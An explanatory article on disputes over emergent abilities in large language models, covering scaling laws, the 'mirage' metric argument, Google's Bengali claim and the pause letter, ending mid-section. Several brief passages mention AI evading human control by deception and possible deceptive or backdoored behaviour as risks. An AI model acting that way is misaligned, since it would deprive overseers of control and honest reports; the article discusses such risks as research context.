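# Disputes over emergent abilities and claimed progress toward AGI

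## Why claims about AI abilities matter to arguments about AI risk

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they have become better at tasks such as translation and programming as companies have built larger ones. Some researchers argue that such systems could become catastrophically dangerous, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Their argument depends partly on claims about what AI systems can do and how suddenly they gain new abilities.

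Claims about AI abilities have drawn sustained criticism since 2022. Some critics argue that sudden gains in ability come from how researchers score tests. Others say that a 2023 Microsoft paper, which reported "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4, was not science. There is also evidence that test questions have leaked into models' training data. Some critics also complain that warnings of danger serve as advertising for the companies that issue them.

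### How a language model learns, and how people test it

Governments initiated the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and more than 100 experts helped produce it. It describes how developers build a model, which is a network of simple units with connections of adjustable strength. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

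Suppose the training text contains the line "248 + 391 = 639". The model processes this as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words; in this example, each digit and sign is one token. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. After the equals sign, a poor model might spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, giving the correct "6" a probability of 0.1, while a better model might give it 0.5. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to it, so the poor model has a loss of 2.30 and the better one 0.69. A model that was certain of the "6" would have a loss of zero. Averaged over a large body of text, loss measures how badly a model predicts.

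Loss depends on the scale of training, which researchers measure in computing operations, parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) or amount of data. When developers raise all three in the right proportions, average loss falls along a smooth curve, a pattern called a scaling law. In its simplest form, the law is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing would cut the loss by about 11%. A company can therefore train a few cheap models, extend the curve, and estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it.

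Customers, however, want a model that can add, not one with a low loss. Researchers test whether a model can add with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and a metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. If the model answers 638 to the sum above, it scores zero on a metric that counts only exact answers and two out of three on one that counts correct digits. The dispute over sudden gains is largely about which metric to use.

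MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models scored 32.4% with GPT-2, 43.9% with GPT-3, 86.4% with GPT-4 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%. A model may also have seen the questions in its training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose this contamination.

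### Smooth loss, surprising abilities

A forecast of a model's average loss does not show which tasks the model will master. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, examines this problem and gives three examples from earlier work. In three-digit addition, GPT-3 versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%, while the 13-billion version scored 8% and the 175-billion version scored 80%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters did little better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark, but the 280-billion version reached 60%. For Google's program-writing models, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

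A model can improve suddenly at one task while its average loss falls smoothly, because any one task is a tiny part of all the text the model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, in which a given day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Three-digit sums, for example, are so rare on the internet that a model could go from failing at them to doing them competently without a visible bend in its average loss curve.

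The evidence for sudden jumps was thin. The GPT-3 version that scored 80% was thirteen times as large as the one that scored 8%, and there was no version in between, so a steep but steady improvement would look the same as a sudden jump. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that in their experience, which they called anecdotal, jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They asked for a systematic study of when and why jumps occur.

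They also ran an experiment that revealed a different kind of surprise, an ability that the models already had but nobody knew about until someone tested for it. They gave language models short descriptions of real defendants from a Florida county and asked whether each would re-offend. Many researchers think no machine should do this task, and nobody had designed the models for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm whose racial bias journalists had already documented. When the description included race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Above roughly 12 billion parameters, this bias grew smoothly with model size.

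An ability can surprise developers because it improves steeply from one model to the next, or because no one has tested for it. Better metrics might remove much of the first problem without helping with the second. Ganguli and colleagues had both problems in mind when they warned that harmful abilities absent from smaller models "may emerge at scale". They added that smooth improvement in overall performance makes matters worse, because a predictable return on investment encourages companies to build and release large models whose particular abilities they cannot foresee.

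### From surprise to precaution

Set out in steps, the argument that draws on such findings runs as follows.

1. AI abilities are growing and becoming more general.
2. Some new abilities arrive without warning.
3. Dangerous abilities could arrive in the same way.
4. Precautions must therefore come before anyone has observed the danger.

The clearest statement of it is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), where Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind called it the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Their examples of dangerous abilities included enabling a non-expert to design a chemical or biological weapon and evading human control by deception. The models of 2023 did not appear to have abilities that severe, they granted, so they wrote their proposals to cover models that *could* have them as well as models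 that do. They proposed that developers assess risks and allow outside scrutiny before release, and suggested that regulators might begin with models trained using more than some very large amount of computing, perhaps 10^26 operations.

The evidence for the first premise is now strong, at least for growth in abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements of the longest software task that AI can finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about half an hour by the start of 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. A later report by the evaluation organisation METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could make abilities grow faster still. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions,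 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Whether such growth amounts to *general* ability is a separate and more contested question.

The second premise drew objections from the start, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that it was debated. Besides citing scaling curves, they pointed out that users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its release. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, can raise its performance a good deal. A developer may therefore test a model honestly and learn months after release that it can do more than the tests showed.

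The third is an extrapolation from harmless tasks such as three-digit addition. A weapons project requires many skills, which need not all improve at once. However, Ganguli and colleagues' explanation for sudden gains, that each task is a small part of a large average, applies equally to harmful tasks.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: if abilities leap suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to limit the harm. The 2026 report adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. If all abilities grew smoothly, the case for early precautions would be weaker but would still stand, because laws and safety tests take years to prepare and steady progress can also outpace them if it is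 fast enough.

### The call for a pause

The argument reached a wide public in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had long campaigned for AI regulation. More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it that month, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the international safety reports, also signed. The institute's count of signatories eventually reached 31,810.

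The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter allowed research in general to continue but called for an end to the "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

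That phrase combines premises 1 and 2, but the letter does not define "emergent". The term had entered the debate in 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues used it in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* for abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. To support its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the letter cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, both from companies with a stake in GPT-4. The first paper it lists as research on risk is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who promptly objected that the letter added to the hype about AI.

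No general pause followed, but some people inside the companies have since supported slowing down. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the Ganguli paper, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the proposal, but identified three drawbacks to basing limits on loss. Among them, loss describes a model after pre-training, so it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Two models with equal loss may therefore differ widely in what they can do. Anyone who wants to limit AI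 abilities must therefore work out how to measure them.

### Where the disputes enter

The argument about metrics bears on premise 2, the claim that abilities arrive without warning. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quoted the pause letter's phrase and contrasted it with new work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. Schaeffer told the institute, speaking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". He still agreed that models perform better as they get bigger.

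Critics of the "Sparks" paper dispute the word "general" in premise 1. Contamination could undermine the claim of growth in the same premise, because a model's scores may rise when it has seen the answers and remembers them. A leaked benchmark could also produce a sudden jump in scores.

The charge of advertising is aimed at the people who assert these steps and does not directly contradict any of the steps. Many of these people work for companies that sell the models, and those companies may gain when the public believes that a product is powerful enough to be feared. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged part of this when they listed prestige among the motives for building large models, which can serve as "an advertisement for the capabilities of an institution". People with a stake in a claim may still be right, but their stake is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can examine.

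Claims about AI abilities have critics and defenders among both AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers start from documented harms, such as biased decisions and the exploitation of workers, and publish chiefly at two conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety researchers also argue from harms they anticipate, up to human extinction. The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn against dismissing ethics researchers as "capability deniers". Ganguli and colleagues presented their evidence of sudden abilities at FAccT, the leading ethics conference, and thanked Gebru for comments on a draft. Open Philanthropy,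 a large funder of safety research, has complained that tests of AI abilities are not on track for the role that safety policies expect them to play.

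## What "emergent abilities" meant

The pause letter did not define "emergent", but the idea has a long history in physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone who knows those laws can work out everything that follows from them. Physicists had the laws needed to explain superconductivity, in which a cold material carries current without resistance, some 30 years before anyone explained it. Anderson argued that a large collection of particles does not simply behave like a small one, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear".

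Wei and colleagues, 16 researchers at Google, DeepMind and two American universities, traced their definition to that essay. They wrote that emergence in general occurs when a change in quantity leads to a change in quality. For language models, they narrowed this to an ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above that level. They added that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the line from the smaller models.

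### The evidence from 2022

Most of the evidence came from earlier papers. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question without changing the model itself. The table lists the main examples and the models on either side of each jump. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and Chinchilla is DeepMind's.

| Task | Model family | Largest model near chance | Next model, clearly above chance | Increase in training operations |
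|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion (2 × 10^22 operations) | 2 times |
| Same | LaMDA | 29 billion | 69 billion (10^23) | 5 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion (5 × 10^23) | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion (6 × 10^23) | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion (2.5 × 10^24) | 9 times |

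The last column matters for any claim of suddenness. The models tested on MMLU are too far apart in scale to tell a jump from a steady climb. The arithmetic results are better evidence, since LaMDA came in 13 sizes and the models on either side of its jump are fairly close in scale. GPT-3's doubling marks only the start of a rise. Ganguli and colleagues had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version still got only 8% of three-digit additions right.

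A model's failure at a task can be a poor guide to how larger models will do. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. PaLM later did better than chance without that redesign, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

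Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only at about 10^23 training operations. Training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at about the same amount of training. The threshold was lower for eight-digit sums, where training models to write out their working helped at 40 million parameters.

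The largest source of examples was BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its creators had already devised a score for "breakthroughness" (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of the tasks by eye into those on which performance improved smoothly, those that showed emergence, and those on which every model was still guessing. Forty tasks fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions to give a clear curve. The two researchers conceded that what counts as "near-random" is a matter of judgement.

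They found no clear pattern in which tasks emerged. Analogies, social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the categories with the highest share of emergent tasks, while arithmetic, the usual example of a sudden ability, had a fairly low share. Berti and colleagues combined this list with the other results and counted 137 emergent abilities in total. That number shows that emergence was common on the benchmarks of 2022, but without a rule for which tasks jump, the list was little help in forecasting the next one.

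### What the 2022 paper conceded

Wei and colleagues raised much of the later criticism in their own paper. They wrote that a metric that accepts only an exact answer "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence." A model that gets more digits right at each larger size still scores zero until it gets them all right. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks on LaMDA and found that loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among small models whose scores had not changed, which means those models were improving in a way the scores did not show.

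Wei and colleagues did not think the choice of metric explained every sudden gain. Such gains also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no half-right answers, and on three tasks where the metric gave partial credit. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the point about metrics into a full counter-argument. Wei and colleagues also plotted scores against loss instead of scale, an approach that other researchers later used to redefine emergence.

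The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because Google had trained PaLM on better data. Instruction-following at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters but soon worked in a model with 11 billion. After OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using human feedback, human raters preferred it to much larger ones. Safety rules that apply only above a set amount of training, such as the 10^26 operations that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, can therefore miss models that gain an ability with less training through better methods.

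The paper also extends the idea to harmful behaviour, under the heading of "emergent risks". But the findings it cites mostly concern harms that change with scale, and the results are mixed. Larger models memorised more of their training text. Bias grew with scale in ambiguous cases on one benchmark but shrank on another about gender and occupations. Larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods, yet the largest Gopher did well on a multiple-choice version of the same test. Deception and hidden "backdoor" vulnerabilities appear only as behaviours that future models might have, or that nobody had yet characterised. The paper therefore contains no observed case of a severely dangerous ability arriving suddenly. Its more practical warning was that enthusiasm for emergence encourages companies to build bigger models, so risks that grow with scale deserve attention even if they grow gradually.

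### Four meanings of one word

An ability can be called emergent because it is *sudden*, meaning that scores rise sharply over a small increase in scale; *unpredictable*, meaning that nobody could have forecast it from smaller models; *untrained*, meaning that the developers never set out to teach it; or *new in kind*, meaning that the system has begun to work in a different way, which was Anderson's concern. Wei and colleagues used more than one of these meanings. They defined emergence by comparing small and large models, inferred that it was unpredictable, and later called the tasks unpredictable in the further sense that pre-training did not explicitly include them.

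None of the four meanings guarantees the others. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Behavior can also change gradually without specific training: the models that Ganguli and colleagues asked to predict re-offending had not been trained to do so, yet their racial bias grew smoothly with size. The meanings call for different responses, too. Unpredictable abilities are a reason to take precautions early, while abilities that developed without specific training are a reason to test models on far more than their makers intended. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, listed emergence among five common claims about language models that are not completely false but have caveats that researchers seldom mention. They warned that repeating such claims uncritically feeds narratives shaped by business interests.

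### Google's Bengali claim

A *60 Minutes* report on Google, which Quartz dates to April 16, 2023, brought the confusion to a television audience. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), correspondent Scott Pelley described "emergent properties" as skills that AI systems teach themselves. He said one Google program had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, then said that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali".

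The program was PaLM, according to BuzzFeed News, and it had seen Bengali in training. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's own paper on the model, which put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data, or about 200 million of 780 billion tokens. Mitchell wrote that a model trained on Bengali will switch to Bengali when someone prompts it in Bengali, and that no system can speak a language it has never had access to.

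Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, only training it to translate or answer questions. But a year earlier its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had gone further, telling a developers' conference that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

That statement was wrong. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training data with software that identifies languages and matches sentences by meaning. They found 826,933 passages written only in Bengali and 43,046 pairs of matching Bengali and English texts. Such software makes mistakes, but they found translation pairs for all 44 languages they studied and concluded that PaLM had been exposed to translations in every one.

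Their tests also show that small changes to a prompt can improve a model's results. They had the full-sized PaLM translate English sentences from Wikipedia into Bengali and scored the results from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human translations. When the prompt named the target language in English, the model scored 27.8 and wrote about a third of its answers in the wrong language. When the prompt gave the name in Bengali, the score rose to 43.5 and almost every answer was in Bengali. With five solved examples, the score reached 47.2. The better prompts drew out an ability in Bengali that the model already had, much as Mitchell described.

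It is less clear how much PaLM owed to the translation pairs. Briakou and colleagues trained small models with and without the passages that contained them, which made up about 0.5% of the data. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing those passages cut the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 12.5 to 5.1 on a standard scale, but that of an 8-billion-parameter model only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models may need fewer direct examples, which gives Google's reply some support, but nobody ran the experiment at PaLM's full 540 billion parameters.

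Of the four meanings, "untrained" fits best, but only if it means that translation was not an explicit goal of training. The broadcast compared no smaller models, so it gave no evidence of a sudden gain. Translation was also foreseeable, since GPT-3 had already shown some ability to do it, and nobody on the programme described any change in how the model worked internally. Pelley's claim that the model had learned a language that was not in its training data was false. Mitchell's correction refutes that claim but does not affect Wei and colleagues' claim, because their definition never required an ability to be absent from the training data.

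Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that "all of Bengali" was an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim". She also objected that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation and lets companies shift responsibility onto their machines.

### Many abilities or one?

Sheng Lu and colleagues proposed a more modest explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Most of the 2022 evidence came from few-shot prompts, which include such examples, so a jump in a score might reflect better use of the examples rather than a new skill such as logic.

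To separate the two, Lu and colleagues tested models without examples. According to Berti and colleagues, the experiment covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). On 20 of the tasks, the models did only marginally better than guessing. The exceptions were a quiz on Hindu mythology, which tests memory, and a task on the grammar of nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language but little reasoning. Wei and colleagues had classified the nonsense-word task as improving smoothly, so it was never emergent by their definition. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge could together account for the results, and that training on instructions improved scores without producing genuine reasoning.

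If the study is right, dozens of surprising abilities come from one general capacity to learn from examples, and forecasters would have far less to track. The risk does not shrink in proportion, because someone who can put three worked examples in a prompt still gets the harmful answer, and the same capacity extends to tasks that no tester has thought of. The study's larger weakness is its age. Berti and colleagues doubt that its findings apply to later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. High scores are not enough to establish how a model gets its answers, but "marginally better than guessing" no longer describes what leading models can do.

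### The stricter sense from complexity science

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell question whether "emergence" is the right word. In complexity science, they argue, a property is emergent when a system has organised itself, suddenly or gradually, so that a short, high-level description predicts its behaviour and the small details no longer matter. For example, engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe from its mass and pressure without following individual molecules.

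They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

1. As parts are added, they take on a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
2. The system passes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into a new organisation.
3. It forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
4. It finds new building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
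5. What it gains from one task carries over to different ones.

A benchmark score cannot establish most of these. They point out that a computer program will also improve abruptly if it does nothing until its author adds the final loop, but nobody would call the result emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues use the term "knowledge-out" emergence for what happens in a crystal or a fluid, where simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, whose complexity may come from the vast body of human text it was trained on. An ability that looks new may therefore have come from that text, as with PaLM's Bengali. To show otherwise, researchers would have to look inside the network.

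OthelloGPT is a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board without being given one. Krakauer and colleagues count this as possible emergence by compression, with no increase in scale. They are unsure because another team described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves. They judge the evidence for language models in general to be provocative but incomplete.

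The philosopher Vladimír Havlík reaches the opposite verdict in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), arguing that neural networks are complex systems whose abilities emerge just as properties do in physics and biology. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but the ability to recognise a cat is spread across the whole network. Training is also so sensitive that altering one connection by about one part in ten billion at the outset can change the result as much as starting again from random values. This is good evidence that nobody can deduce a network's behaviour from its parts, but it does not provide the simpler, predictive description of that behaviour that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

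Berti and colleagues favour the stricter test, and note that nobody has applied it to most of the 137 catalogued abilities. The test matters less for judging danger than for science, since a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous however it works internally. It could matter a good deal for prediction. If researchers knew which internal mechanism an ability depends on, they could look for that mechanism in smaller models before any score began to improve.

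## The argument that emergence comes from the choice of metric

In April 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a researcher's choice of metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump. They proposed scoring small models' answers differently, which could show improvement without looking inside the models. Rylan Schaeffer, then a second-year graduate student, had attended a lecture on emergent abilities. He told Stanford HAI that many of them seemed to appear only when researchers evaluated models in certain very specific ways.

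The Stanford team defined an emergent ability as one that rises sharply and unpredictably. They claimed that the same answers from a family of models can show a sudden jump when scored with one metric and a steady climb when scored with another. Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2022, as had the BIG-Bench team, but the Stanford team put it into equations and derived testable predictions. The paper won one of the two Outstanding Main Track awards at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that received 13,300 submissions that year, according to Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*.

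### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from loss. Imagine a family of models that differ only in N, their number of parameters, and suppose that the average loss per token falls as a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative number, so the loss shrinks as N grows. This is the scaling law described earlier, with the number of parameters in place of the amount of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration and do not need the loss to follow it exactly.

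Reversing the logarithm in the definition of loss gives the model's chance of producing the right token:

p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose that a task needs an answer of L tokens, such as a sum with a five-digit result. (L stands for length here, not for loss.) Exact-match accuracy gives one point if every token is right and none otherwise. If the model has the same chance p on every token, and success on one token has no bearing on the others, then

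accuracy ≈ p^L

A more forgiving metric, token edit distance, counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. On average that comes to

expected errors ≈ L(1 − p)

For a five-token answer, the two metrics give these results:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy (p^5) | Expected errors, 5(1 − p) |
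|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token from the average answer, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but accuracy gains 14 percentage points from the first increase and 42 from the second. The contrast is greater among weaker models. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 4.5 to 2.5, while accuracy rises only from 0.001% to 3%, which looks like a flat line on most graphs.

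A small test set flattens the line further. A model with p = 0.3 gets about one five-token answer in 400 completely right. On 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, and a researcher might conclude that it cannot do the task. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test too few large models, so the whole rise can fall between two points on a graph.

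The equations also imply that a longer answer shifts the rise in accuracy to larger models without making it steeper on the usual graph, which has a logarithmic axis for model size. Accuracy equals e^(−L × loss), so a five-token answer needs one-fifth of the loss per token to reach the same accuracy as a one-token answer. If loss halves whenever model size doubles, that takes a model five times as large, so the curve for the longer answer has the same shape but sits further to the right. The steepness depends on how quickly the loss on that task falls as models grow.

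That loss can fall much faster than the average loss in a scaling law. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition went from 8% to 80% as its training computation grew about thirteenfold. If accuracy equals e^(−L × loss), the loss on those sums fell by a factor of about 11. Under the earlier example of a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, the same increase would cut average loss by about 12%. The metric can explain why researchers missed the early part of the improvement at addition, but not why the improvement was so fast.

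Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation because the model makes only one choice. Multiple Choice Grade gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and zero otherwise. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. For two options, Schaeffer and colleagues give it as the squared difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the correct option, so lower is better.

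Suppose four successive models give the correct option probabilities of 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the grade jumps between the two middle models even though their probabilities hardly differ. Their Brier scores, 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16, show no such jump. The choice of metric can therefore explain a jump on one question, but a benchmark averages over many. If the answers to different questions switch from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average grade climbs gradually. The average jumps only if many answers switch at about the same size, which depends on the models as well as the metric.

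### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their equations on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, in the four sizes OpenAI then offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, improvement looked gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

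The extra questions are strong evidence that the smaller models could do some arithmetic. The evidence that ability rises smoothly is weaker, because four model sizes are too few to rule out a sudden jump, and the largest model was 26 times the size of the next one down. Berti and colleagues add that the graph with more test data uses a logarithmic scale for accuracy, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also calls the match with its equations "qualitative" and offers no statistical test of it.

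Berti and colleagues also doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If a model outputs 2724 for 4237 + 5487 instead of 9724, the metric may count only one wrong token, even though the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to using edit distance to measure how useful an answer is. It matters less for detecting whether a model is learning to add, because a model would rarely get three of four digits right by chance.

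For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, because companies had kept models such as PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla private. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They measured it with an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one size to the next. Emergence appeared under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under two, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match.

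Berti and colleagues say the emergence score is too strict, because Schaeffer and colleagues count only values above 100. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score just 8.5. The 92% figure comes from Wei's own list, so that cutoff doesn't affect it, but the number of BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics does. If most tasks use them, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause.

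Switching metrics on the same task avoids that problem. The team picked BIG-Bench tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared. This is the most direct evidence outside arithmetic, but it covers only a few tasks in one model family.

The Brier score also has a weakness, because it can improve without a model getting better at choosing the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) illustrates this with two models that ignore the question. On a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears twice as good, although neither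 does better than chance. Smooth improvement on the Brier score may therefore partly reflect models becoming less overconfident.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create sudden abilities in image models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, and found that the error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counted only images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and the networks seemed to gain a sudden ability to rebuild images. Other networks seemed to gain a sudden ability to recognise handwritten characters when the researchers gave credit only for several correct answers in a row. Miranda explained in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) that the team wanted to change one variable and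 show that it caused the jump.

The vision experiments prove that a metric alone can produce what looks like emergence. But showing that a metric produced a particular jump in a language model requires rescoring that model's own answers, as the team did with GPT-3 and LaMDA.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggested that some jumps might be due to chance. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They estimated about a million possible combinations, although these figures multiply to 88,000. If chance produced a jump in only one in a thousand of those 88,000, there would still be 88 false discoveries. Chance could therefore explain some of the odder entries on Wei's list, but it is a poor explanation for arithmetic, where both GPT-3 and LaMDA improved sharply.

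### What the equations leave out

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that a model's error rate is not constant. They also ignore answers that are too long or too short, and describe one step of the derivation as an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry". They defend the equations by saying that the results resemble published graphs.

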